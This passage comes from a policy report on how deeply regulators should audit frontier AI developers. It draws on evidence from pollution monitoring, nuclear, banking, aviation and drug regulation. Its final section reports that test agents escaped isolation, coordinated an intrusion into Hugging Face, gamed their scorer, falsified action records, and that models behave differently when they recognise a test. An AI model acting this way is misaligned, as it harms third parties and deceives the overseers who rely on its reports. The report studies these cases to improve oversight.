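| How often the monitor should run | Extra pollution on unmonitored days: Zou, 2001–2013 | Extra pollution when the monitor was off: Inspector General, 2014–2020 |
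|---|---|---|
| Every sixth day | 1.6% | Inconclusive |
| Every third day | Under 0.3%, could be chance | About 9% |
| Every day | None on the six-day calendar | About 4% |

The agency's air pollution office disputed the Inspector General's findings without sharing the analyses behind its objection, but it stopped publishing the calendar in December 2024. The errors may matter for screening even if they are small on average. The Inspector General identified 173 monitoring sites where the air was significantly dirtier when the monitor was off. Including the difference in the readings would have moved 31 of these sites from meeting the pollution standard to failing it.

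The six-day calendar is a real example of a trick from Burnat and Davidson's simulations, in which a company behaved well only when it expected a check and was never caught. An AI developer that knows the date of its yearly audit could move staff into safety testing the month before. Zou's results suggest that the developers closest to breaking a rule would be the most likely to try this. However, if the developer logs every test and release, an auditor who arrives in December can check what happened in June, which a pollution monitor cannot do. Access to a year of tamper-evident logs may therefore do more to prevent this trick than several extra visits.

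Auditors should also be careful about what they reveal during an audit. The EPA Office of Inspector General describes a company in Texas that received readings from a nearby state monitor every five minutes and allegedly used them to change its emissions so that the monitor would detect less. A developer that could see an auditor's test results as they came in could similarly adjust its model to the test questions.

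Independent assignment may not be enough to keep auditors honest. In China, outside firms operate the official pollution monitors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that the choice of firm for each city is unrelated to the city's economy or environment. But some cities also sign other contracts with the firm that runs their monitors, and reported air pollution drops noticeably around the time they sign. The cities might have cleaned up their air at that time, but the contracts also give the firm a reason to report cleaner air. A regulator that assigns auditors to AI developers should therefore ban them from selling those developers anything else.

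### Penalties that rise with a firm's record

A regulator can use information about a firm's past to make its threats stronger, by punishing repeat offenders more severely. The Environmental Protection Agency does this for air pollution. It designates the worst repeat offenders as high priority violators, who face much higher fines.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effect of treating repeat offenders more harshly, using a model of when each plant invests in cleaner equipment, fitted to data on plants and enforcement. They estimated that if the agency treated repeat offenders like any others but collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would be about 2.6 times as great. Keeping damage at the same level without the harsher treatment would require about six times as much in fines.

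An example shows why rising fines can be efficient. Suppose an AI developer's faulty safety procedure will cause one violation a year for five years, and repairing it costs $8 million. If every fine were $1 million, the developer would pay $5 million in fines rather than repair the fault. If the fine rose to $3 million after the first violation, as the maximum does in Illinois, ignoring the fault would cost $13 million, so the developer would repair it. A developer with a single accidental violation would still pay only $1 million.

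These estimates are less certain than Zou's because the agency never ended its policy. The researchers had to simulate what plants would do if it had, so the estimated size of the effect depends on how well their model describes plants' decisions. Still, escalation gives a regulator a good reason to want detailed records of past violations. It can use them to identify firms that should no longer be excused, whereas Crémer's regulator uses its information to excuse a sound firm.

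### Publishing violations

In most of these studies, the firm, the regulator and the public all learned something, so it is hard to tell whose learning produced the effect. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) isolates the effect of publication. In 2009, the US workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff. Employers just above and just below the cutoff had much the same violations and paid almost the same fines, but only those above it appeared in press releases.

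Johnson found that after a press release about one workplace, others followed the rules better and had fewer injuries. The agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The evidence suggests that employers feared a damaging reaction from their workers. Johnson's comparison of employers on either side of the penalty cutoff for press releases would be misleading if officials had raised the worst employers' penalties just enough to publicize them, because the two groups would then differ in more than publicity.

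Publicity could put similar pressure on frontier developers, because they compete for a small number of researchers, many of whom care about safety. But the press releases named an employer and described what it had done wrong. A redacted audit report that mentions an unspecified weakness in security controls would give employees much less to react to. The effect on other firms may also be smaller in AI, where each developer already follows news about the others closely.

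A regulator can publish what an auditor has found without requiring a deeper audit. This takes little extra work, but it also gives a developer more reason to avoid having anything for the auditor to find.

### Problems that companies do not write down

The clearest evidence of this comes from companies that have suffered a cyberattack, which usually hire specialists to find out how the attackers got in. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed more than sixty people involved in these investigations, including lawyers, investigators and insurers. They found that lawyers often direct the investigation, largely because they hope legal privilege will keep its findings out of later lawsuits.

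To protect that privilege, the lawyers may tell investigators not to recommend improvements, limit which company staff can see the findings, and refuse to give written material to insurers or regulators. They often ask investigators not to write a final report. The company still investigates, but an auditor has much less to read, and the company's engineers may not learn how to prevent the next attack.

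Interviews can show that this happens and why, but not how often, or how many later breaches it causes. The interviews also lack a comparison group of companies with no reason to fear lawsuits. Companies mainly fear being sued by customers and investors, so a regulator that could guarantee confidentiality might get more cooperation. California's SB 813 may reduce cooperation, because a developer's lawyers will want to keep unfavourable findings out of an audit that a court may read.

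Pollution monitoring offers some statistical evidence of the same behaviour, although by state and local agencies instead of companies. These agencies run the monitors and can skip up to a quarter of scheduled readings without invalidating the results. The EPA Office of Inspector General found about 4 per cent more pollution when daily monitors were off. This might be because agencies scheduled maintenance for days they expected to be smoggy, but a wildfire could also both pollute the air and cut power to a monitor. A 2022 analysis by EPA staff, which the Inspector General describes, found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle monitors missed more readings on heavily polluted days than on other days, but it found no such pattern across the network as a whole.

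This is easy to hide when auditors examine only a few records. When the Environmental Protection Agency audited the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency in 2024, its staff examined about 20 readings in detail. The Inspector General estimates that the local agency would have submitted about 446,000 entries for fine particles alone over the period, including nearly 3,000 that explained why a reading was missing. An auditor who samples an AI developer's test results could likewise overlook tests the developer cancelled, unless the auditor also asks for a list of planned tests and checks what happened to each one.

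Studies of self-audits by polluting firms provide less direct evidence. If fear of penalties stops firms from looking for violations, protecting firms that look should reduce pollution. Guerrero and Innes compared American states that adopted different audit laws. Limited protection for self-audits was associated with lower pollution, as this argument predicts, while sweeping immunity was associated with higher pollution, probably because firms no longer had much to fear from a violation. However, states chose their own laws, and a state where industry had enough influence to win immunity may have been lax in other ways. The study measured pollution rather than how thoroughly firms investigated themselves.

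The EPA's policy of reducing fines for self-reported violations seems to have brought in mostly minor ones. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico found that self-reported violations more often concerned paperwork, and less often concerned emissions, than those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Firms may have avoided looking for serious problems, found them and kept quiet, or had fewer of them than the firms the EPA chose to inspect. A regulator of AI developers should therefore not take a large number of voluntary reports as proof that it is hearing about the most dangerous faults.

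### Weaker threats or less investigation?

Theory predicts two failures, and the data better support the prediction that firms will investigate less. Interviewees in the breach study described this behaviour and its motive directly, and the results on audit laws are consistent with this explanation. I think the evidence is moderate that legal risk changes what organisations record, but weak for any estimate of how much less they investigate. None of these studies measured how many tests a company cancelled because a regulator would see the results.

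There is less evidence that better information weakens a regulator's threats. The bank ratings show that officials with a reason to be lenient often are, but they don't show that learning more about a firm made officials lenient. Like the experiments, these studies never isolated the effect of what a regulator knew about a firm's type, so Crémer's argument remains untested. Closer supervision reduced risk among savings lenders and large banks, where researchers could measure its overall effect. If better-informed officials deterred less in those industries, the loss was therefore either small or outweighed by the benefit of supervisors finding problems and making the banks correct them.

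## Disclosure rules in other industries, and where the comparison with AI fails

The bank supervisors in the previous section could read almost any document in a bank, but the public never saw the ratings they gave. Other industries have different rules about what inspectors, officials and the public can see, often written in response to a problem that had already done harm. The table compares the main American rules.

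| Arrangement | What the inspector obtains | Who else sees it | What can follow | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: government inspectors | Daily access to the plant, its records and its staff | The public sees assessments of each plant | Repairs; enforcement action | Plants that behave well only during inspections |
| Nuclear: the industry's own reviews | Detailed findings and a grade | Member companies and an insurer; officials may read the reports | Peer pressure; new managers; higher premiums | Staff who are less open with a regulator |
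| Banks: examinations | Loan files, risk models, board papers | The bank's directors | Orders; blocked mergers | Hidden losses, without starting a bank run |
| Banks: stress tests | Detailed data on loans and investments | The public sees each bank's result | Higher capital requirements | Investors who cannot tell sound banks from weak ones |
| Aviation: incident reports | Pilots' and controllers' accounts of mistakes | The public, without names | Warnings to others; rarely a penalty | Mistakes that nobody else noticed |
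| Aviation: certification | Designs and test results, many checked by the manufacturer's staff | Mostly officials | Refusal or grounding | Too few government engineers |
| Medicines | Full trial data | The public sees a summary | No approval, no sale | Companies that test too little or hide bad results |
| Company accounts | Internal financial records | The public sees the auditor's opinion | Investors sell; regulators investigate | Investors who cannot check the books |

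### Nuclear power

Since 1978, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept its own inspectors inside nuclear plants, with at least two now assigned to each. These resident inspectors visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees about safety concerns, sometimes at night or on weekends. A federal regulation requires the plant to give them office space and "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees. Because the inspectors are there every day, a plant can't easily improve its behaviour just for inspections, as some American counties seem to have done by reducing pollution on days when monitors were running. To keep inspectors independent, the NRC moves them after seven years at most and discourages them from socialising with plant staff. It also publishes its inspection procedures and assessment data.

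The nuclear industry also has its own inspectors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies that run nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which reviews each plant using teams that include staff from other plants. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (GAO, 1991), a review by Congress's auditors, found that INPO evaluated plants about every 17 months and applied standards above the legal minimum. INPO has no legal power over its members, but Claims Journal (2010) reports that chief executives must attend a meeting on the evaluations, where those in charge of poorly performing plants have to account for the results.

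After a poor review, INPO usually documents the problem and its causes and works with the plant to fix it, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026). Slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, list harsher steps, such as going to the company's board, replacing executives and pressing for a shutdown. In slides at the Stanford research centre CISAC, former INPO head James Ellis includes numerical grades and insurance rates among the reasons that INPO works. In Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026), NRC chair Ho Nieh says INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

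The deepest inspections of American nuclear plants are confidential, and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which carries them out, cannot fine anyone. INPO officials told the Government Accountability Office that publishing the evaluations would make plants less open and encourage them to aim for the legal minimum. When a campaign group sued for INPO's reports on plant incidents, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took INPO's side. Both bodies considered confidentiality indispensable to the quality of the reports, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990). An appeals court went further in 1992 and, according to the Department of Justice, protected business information that a company gave the government voluntarily and did not customarily publish. INPO and the NRC knew the industry well, but they also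 had an interest in secrecy, and nobody measured how much less plants would have revealed without it.

The NRC's inspectors have to read INPO's evaluations, but in 1991 they could not keep copies or use the evaluations as a basis for regulatory action. This resembles the barrier suggested in the section on commitment, which would keep evidence about a company's underlying riskiness away from officials who set penalties. Officials could make an exception for urgent dangers and ask the plant what it had done to correct the problem. NRC staff could not name a case in which they had used this exception, so the barrier seems to have worked. But they also said inspectors usually knew about serious problems already, so the NRC may have had little reason to use the evaluations.

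Relying on INPO also had drawbacks. In 1982, the NRC cut its own special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work. Over two years around 1990, it also decided about 12 times not to issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. Camacho reports that the NRC now plans to reduce inspections again, and that Nieh defends the plan by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Yet only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors has joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. The NRC could end up relying on a private inspector whose scheme some of the least experienced companies have not joined.

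GAO also describes an inspection that looked at the wrong things. In 1984, an NRC team examined management controls at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Soon afterwards, equipment failures and operator errors disabled the plant's feedwater system. The NRC had identified a potential problem with the system in 1979 and recommended adding another pump, but gave the company time to study alternatives. After the failure, the NRC developed inspections that follow one safety system from its design through testing and installation. If inspectors find a fault, they look for the management failure that caused it. An AI auditor with limited time could follow one safety filter from its design to the product that customers use, and would probably learn more than by reading every safety policy.

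### Banking

Examiners review the largest American banks throughout the year. They read loan files and board papers, question staff, check each bank's own estimates of risk, and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5. A poor rating can block a merger or raise the bank's deposit insurance premium. Directors learn the rating, but the bank may not publish it. Secrecy protects banks from runs, since depositors who learned of a poor rating might withdraw their money and bring down a bank that could have recovered.

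Stress tests are more public. The Federal Reserve uses them to estimate how much a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, it published results for each of the 19 largest banks and found that ten needed about $75 billion of extra capital between them. The Treasury had promised to supply capital that investors would not, so the banks that fell short could still get it.

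*Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) examines how much a regulator should publish. As an illustration, suppose that each of ten banks needs to raise 100 to survive a recession. Five hold assets worth 120 and five hold assets worth 90, but only the regulator knows which. If the regulator publishes nothing, investors will pay the average value of 105 for any bank's assets, and all ten banks survive. If it publishes everything, the five weak banks can raise only 90 each and fail.

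In a worse recession, a strong bank's assets might be worth 110 and a weak bank's 80. The average is 95, so all ten banks would fail if the regulator disclosed nothing, and only the five strong ones would survive under full disclosure. The regulator does best by passing the five strong banks and two of the weak ones. Investors will pay about 101 for the assets of each bank that passes, so seven banks survive. Goldstein and Leitner show that the best policy may be full disclosure, no disclosure or something in between, depending on the banks' condition.

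This argument for partial secrecy is much weaker for AI. A weak bank becomes safer if investors mistake it for a strong one, because it can then raise money. Customers' misplaced trust in a dangerous AI model does nothing to fix it, and the model may do more harm if more people use it. An alarming audit report could still scare off investors and leave the developer with less money to repair the fault, so a regulator might reasonably delay publication for a few weeks. The argument limits only what is published, not what the regulator learns, since the regulator in the banking model already knows the condition of every bank.

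A regulator must also decide how much to reveal about the test itself. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Leitner and Williams find that banks will game a test if they know the regulator's model, but may avoid useful lending if they do not. Suppose a sound loan would earn a bank $3 million, but the bank thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a secret model will misjudge the loan and cost it $20 million. The expected penalty is $4 million, so the bank does not lend. If the regulator halved the risk of failing by making the test easier, the expected penalty would fall to $2 million and the bank would lend. Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be worthwhile, for example if a shortage of capital would do little harm.

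An AI developer that didn't know how an auditor would test for help with biological weapons might make its model refuse ordinary questions from biology students. If the developer knew the exact questions, it could prepare the model for those alone. The regulator could publish the subjects and the pass mark but keep the questions secret. Leitner and Williams's result supports more secrecy when a failure would do great harm, as it would with a biological weapon. In October 2025, however, the Federal Reserve proposed publishing important details of its models that it had kept secret for years.

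### Aviation

Since 1976, American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics have been able to report their own mistakes to a programme that NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names before it shares the reports. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless it involved an accident or a crime. The programme produces information about near misses that an inspector would probably never discover.

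The Aviation Safety Reporting System's promise of leniency is easier to believe than the Environmental Protection Agency's non-binding penalty discounts, because the FAA normally doesn't learn who sent a report to NASA. A similar programme could let an AI engineer report a failed safety filter without telling the regulator or the employer who made the mistake. However, there are so few frontier developers that removing names might not hide which company the report was about.

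The FAA lacks the staff to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve parts on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing itself had certified 96 per cent of the 737 MAX's parts. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made this software more powerful late in development. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA about the change, and the FAA had left the software out of its training requirements for pilots.

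The FAA could have demanded more information, but it depended on Boeing's employees to know what to ask for. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of the employees who represented the FAA reported "undue pressure" from management, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Congress responded in 2020 by limiting self-certification of critical systems and protecting whistleblowers. AI auditors could face the same problem when the company chooses which staff they may interview, as OpenAI does under its agreement with Apollo Research. A broad right to documents may not solve it if nobody has written down the important change.

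### Medicines and company accounts

American companies may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. They must submit detailed data from their trials, and the agency's statisticians can repeat the analysis instead of trusting the company's summary. Since 2007, companies have also had to list most trials in a public register soon after enrolling the first patient, so if a company hides a bad result, others can see that a result is missing. A list of planned safety tests could do the same for AI.

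This approval rule largely prevents deliberate ignorance, because a company earns nothing from an untested product, though the regulator still has to judge how good the tests are. The main drawback is delay. Trials of a medicine often take years, and an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period.

The FDA publishes much less than it sees. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes its rules for medical devices. The agency releases nothing until it has made a decision, then publishes a summary without confidential details. Even limited publication can affect a company. The paper cites SuperGen, whose share price plummeted after the FDA revealed that the company had overstated how well its cancer drug worked.

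Auditors of company accounts also examine private evidence and publish a conclusion. As under Illinois's AI law, the company pays its auditor. Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and another $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it audited honestly. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors.

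The Board publishes some of the defects it finds in an audit firm only if the firm fails to correct them within 12 months. An AI regulator could offer developers similar terms for repairable faults, which would encourage them to make repairs quickly without revealing weaknesses to attackers. Raji and colleagues also cite evidence that auditors whom the Board could inspect did better work than those it could not, most of whom audited foreign companies. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the finding fits the experiment in Gujarat, where repeat checks were part of a reform that made auditors more honest.

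Financial auditors promise only "reasonable assurance" that accounts are accurate. Brundage and colleagues note that many people wrongly believe an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, although audits have a poor record of detecting it. An AI audit that assumes the developer is honest could create the same false confidence.

### Patterns across industries

Every audit system that Raji and colleagues surveyed gives auditors some access to confidential information. They conclude that AI developers' need for secrecy is not a good reason to refuse access. They also warn that an audit may be little better than a company checking itself if the company chooses and pays the auditor and sets the scope, and if little is done afterwards. Auditors with access can still miss problems. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, the accounting firm PwC missed major violations when it inspected suppliers,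 partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit systems, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. Governments did more of the auditing themselves where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. Where governments did more of the auditing, they also had deeper access. Officials could demand information at any time in aviation, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity, but only on suspicion in accounting and power-grid cybersecurity. For AI, the paper recommends that governments take a direct part in tests for the most serious dangers, especially tests that need access to a model's internals, and leave most checks of management and security to supervised private auditors.

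Stein and colleagues estimated how many people a regulator would need to audit AI developers by scaling other regulators' audit staff to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue, their figure for the United States in 2024. Matching the staffing level for medical devices would take 100 to 200 people, and matching the level for aviation would take 600 to 900. They call these rough estimates and acknowledge that an industry's revenue may not reflect how many audits it needs. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, partly because governments cannot match the AI industry's salaries.

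Stein and colleagues describe how industries are audited but did not measure whether the audits work. Some of their measures were crude, such as counting news search results to estimate how much the public cares about a risk. Some industries may also have shallow audits because companies lobbied for them. The pattern across industries is therefore better evidence that deep access is practical than that it is right for AI. Several features of AI also make the comparison less reliable.

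### Few developers and no accident record

A threat to close one of the few frontier developers is hard to believe (see the section on commitment). This is a reason for deeper audits, because a regulator that can't rely on the threat of closure needs enough detail to order specific repairs or prove a violation that carries a fine. Deep audits are also more affordable when there are few companies to examine.

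Defenders of the analogy can point out that nuclear power and aviation are concentrated too. Stein and colleagues put nuclear generation at 1,500 and assume about 1,900 for AI on a standard concentration index, where a monopoly scores 10,000. Regulators in these industries can also stop a product without closing the company. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for about 20 months, and Boeing survived. An AI regulator could likewise withdraw one model while customers went back to the previous one. I find this reply convincing for a fault in a single model, but less so for a fault in a training method the developer has used for all its models.

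Competition weakens the comparison between AI developers and members of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Nuclear companies often sell electricity in different regions, so one can reveal a fault to another without losing many customers. AI developers mostly compete for the same customers. INPO's members also cooperate because they believe that one accident could ruin the whole industry. AI developers may come to believe the same, but nuclear start-ups have been reluctant to join INPO, which suggests that a shared reputation is not always enough to make companies cooperate.

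The lack of an accident record is a more serious difference. Suppose ten AI developers have each operated for three years without a catastrophe. Even if each had a 9.5 per cent chance of causing one in any given year, independently of the others, there would be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no catastrophes. A regulator therefore cannot learn much about catastrophic risk from the absence of catastrophes, and has to examine safeguards, tests and decisions. That is a reason for a deeper audit, but without accidents to study, nobody knows which findings best predict a disaster, so collecting more of them may not help officials rank developers by risk.

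Safety engineers analyse hazards in advance and study near misses, and Brundage and colleagues argue that many catastrophes are avoidable with enough attention to both. AI developers already have plenty of minor failures to study. But while engineers understand nuclear reactors well enough to estimate how much a failed pump raises the chance of a meltdown, they cannot yet make a similar estimate for a failed AI safety filter. Reports of near misses are still worth collecting from AI developers, but a regulator should be cautious about turning them into a precise risk score.

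### Immature standards and changing systems

Auditors with clear standards know which evidence to collect and when to stop. An AI auditor without such standards may need more access to find out what matters, and the results will be harder to use. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made their judgements more consistent. If two AI auditors disagreed that often, a large fine based on one auditor's opinion would depend partly on luck, which would give developers less reason to take care.

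Immature standards are therefore a reason for deeper audits but smaller penalties for matters of judgement. A regulator could still impose large fines for clear violations, such as falsifying a test. Supporters of the analogy reply that every industry began without good standards. Stein and colleagues found that officials in aviation, healthcare and other industries used what they learned from continued access to companies to write standard guidelines. Private auditors could then take over some of the work. On this view, access should be deepest at the start and may become shallower as the standards improve. I think this is the most useful lesson from other industries, but it depends on officials seeing the evidence themselves. In Illinois, most of that evidence would stay with the auditor and the developer.

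AI systems also change faster than most products. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and that developers have sometimes updated a model while outside testers were still examining it. If a developer changes its main model every month, a yearly audit will miss most of the versions released before the next one. This is a reason for more frequent checks, even if each covers less, and for the automatic monitoring described in the first section.

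Regulators in other industries also oversee things that keep changing. Banks change their investments every day, which is one reason examiners stay all year. The NRC has carried out special inspections of changes made to nuclear plants during long shutdowns. The 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator treats a new version as a small change to an old design. Boeing had obtained approval for it as an updated 737, an aircraft that first flew in 1967. The EU's Code of Practice carries the same risk because it exempts similar models from outside testing. An auditor would need enough access to check that a model really is similar, because a small change in training can greatly change what it does.

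### Developers unsure of their own risk

A bank usually knows more about its loans than an examiner does, so examiners can learn a lot from its files. An AI developer may not know whether its model is dangerous, so even complete and honestly kept files might not contain the answer. This is a reason for auditors to run more tests of their own, but it weakens the case for reading every internal document. It also makes voluntary reporting less useful, since a developer can't report a danger it hasn't discovered.

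Medicines are a better comparison. A drug company does not know whether a new medicine works until it runs a trial, and the law makes it find out before selling. A regulator could do the same for AI, perhaps through the staged releases that Guerreiro and colleagues proposed. Drug trials can also use patients who resemble those who will later take the medicine. Tests for catastrophic misuse cannot imitate real conditions as well, because testers cannot responsibly let volunteers release a virus. A model might also behave differently if its inputs looked like a test. AI regulators can still require companies to produce evidence before a release, but they should expect it to be less conclusive than evidence from drug trials.

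### Dangerous secrets and internal use

Auditors may leak an AI model's weights or a way around its safety filters, and each extra person with access adds to the risk. If each auditor has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 per cent with two auditors and almost 10 per cent with 20. This is a reason to let fewer people see the most sensitive material, and perhaps to make the audit shallower if the extra access would reveal little about safety.

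Defenders of the analogy can reply that nuclear plants and aircraft makers have dangerous secrets too. In the cases Stein and colleagues studied, governments were more involved where information was more sensitive, and audits still took place. They suggest security clearances for people who examine the internals of highly capable AI models. Auditors can also learn from material without taking it away. NRC inspectors could read INPO's evaluations but not keep them, and Raji and colleagues describe how the National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluates face recognition systems through a special interface that protects the companies' models. These methods would answer most of the objection, but they work less well when the finding itself is dangerous, because an auditor can remember a simple way around a filter without keeping a copy. A regulator could require the developer to fix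 such a weakness before the auditor describes it to anyone else.

Audits of AI may also have to come earlier. Regulators approve a medicine or aircraft before the public uses it, but an AI model can do harm before its release. Employees may give it access to the company's code and computers, or use it to help build the next model. An attacker could also steal it. An auditor who arrives just before the public launch may be too late to prevent any of this. Internal use is therefore a reason for auditors to obtain more information, especially access to unreleased models and records of what they can do inside the company.

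This difference is smaller than it appears. American drug companies need the FDA's permission before they test most new medicines on people, well before they apply to sell them. The NRC stations some resident inspectors at reactors still under construction. An AI regulator could similarly require a first review before employees give a new model broad access to the company's systems. It would need to define "broad access" clearly, because developers run many experimental models that never leave a small research team, and fully auditing each one would take auditors' time away from the few models with real power inside the company.

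## What audits of AI developers have shown so far

Outside teams have begun to examine AI developers from the inside, including their unreleased models. The reviews from 2025 and 2026 are case reports, each done with the developer's agreement, and nobody knows how the developer would have behaved without the review. They can show what an auditor finds with more access, but not how much safer that access makes a company.

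### Inside OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and one from Redwood Research. They reported their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

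The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had encouraged the misbehaviour. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered. These left out similar message boards that agents had used in training since May and a compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13. The agreement excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

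The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more. By the end of their six days, they had about 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million entries from the main message board and answers from nine OpenAI researchers.

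With nearly all the relevant transcripts, Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Transcripts chosen for signs of intrusion would have been a poor basis for estimating how many joined. Many agents had received impossible tasks, and their written reasoning suggested that they were attacking Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. A tester who only queried the finished models would have learned none of this.

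The investigators also found that agents had falsified some of their recorded actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, always in small experiments. An auditor who read ten transcripts at random would have a 48 per cent chance of seeing none of these cases. With 50 transcripts, the chance would fall below 3 per cent.

But reading even 50 would have been slow, because most were extremely long. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. These reviewers also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. Wijk and colleagues expect that they missed other errors, and could not rule out that the reviewers had deliberately deceived them. Access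 to more files adds little depth to an audit if the auditor cannot read them reliably.

OpenAI had already shut down and encrypted the main model involved because of the incident, not the investigation. OpenAI's own report drew partly on the investigators' work, but they did not see it before publication or check its claims. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators in a fuller inquiry would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures address the causes, which METR thinks could take weeks or months. A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume similar work would need those answers more than an exact account of the attack.

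The investigators acknowledged worrying that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They stand by their conclusions, but said this concern affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Even an unpaid auditor may go easy on a developer if access depends on an invitation, and a legal right of access would remove that reason for leniency.

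### Checking a developer's own account of its risks

Anthropic writes reports on the risks its models pose and has asked METR to review them. For a pilot report in the summer of 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR later reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 report on AI systems taking over AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to indicate which of its conclusions rest on evidence the public can't see.

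Unlike the public, METR could tell whether the five gaps in a report protected a trade secret or hid a weak argument, and it could say publicly whether the argument held up. But a reviewer who starts from a company's own report mostly learns what the company already knows, and has to assume that its staff are answering honestly.

Attacking a safeguard can reveal vulnerabilities that nobody at the company has noticed and that no amount of reading would uncover. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had done the same at OpenAI, also for three weeks and with similar results. These two exercises are good evidence that auditors should run their own tests, as the theory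 of deliberate ignorance also suggested.

Unfavourable findings evidently did not stop either company from agreeing to more scrutiny. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in October and November, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another test of its monitoring. These two companies may be unusually willing to be examined, though, so others might react differently.

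Auditors sometimes need a model without its normal protections. Filters that block requests about hacking hindered the Hugging Face investigation until OpenAI provided a version without them. Testing without filters also matters for screening. Suppose two models each complete a harmful task in 1 per cent of attempts with their filters on. With the filters off, the first completes it half the time and the second 2 per cent of the time. An auditor who tested only the public versions would rate them equally safe, but the first would be far more dangerous if someone stole its weights.

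### Models that recognise a test

A test is less informative if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study in which Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average. When the person appeared to work for an AI company, the models gave more cautious answers and reasoned at greater length. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says newer models don't, which makes the change in behaviour harder to spot.

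A shallow audit can be much weaker even if the model recognises only some of the tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of real tasks. If it never recognises a test, an auditor who runs 200 tests has about a 2 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If it recognises four-fifths of them and behaves perfectly in those, that chance rises to 45 per cent. Running 1,000 tests would bring it back to about 2 per cent, but no number of tests would be enough if the model recognised all of them.

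Records of a model's ordinary work avoid part of this problem. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must sample a model's behavior when it does not detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that such samples do not help auditors anticipate problems that have not yet occurred. Auditors probably need both records and tests, because records show how often known problems arise and tests can put a model in situations that are still rare.

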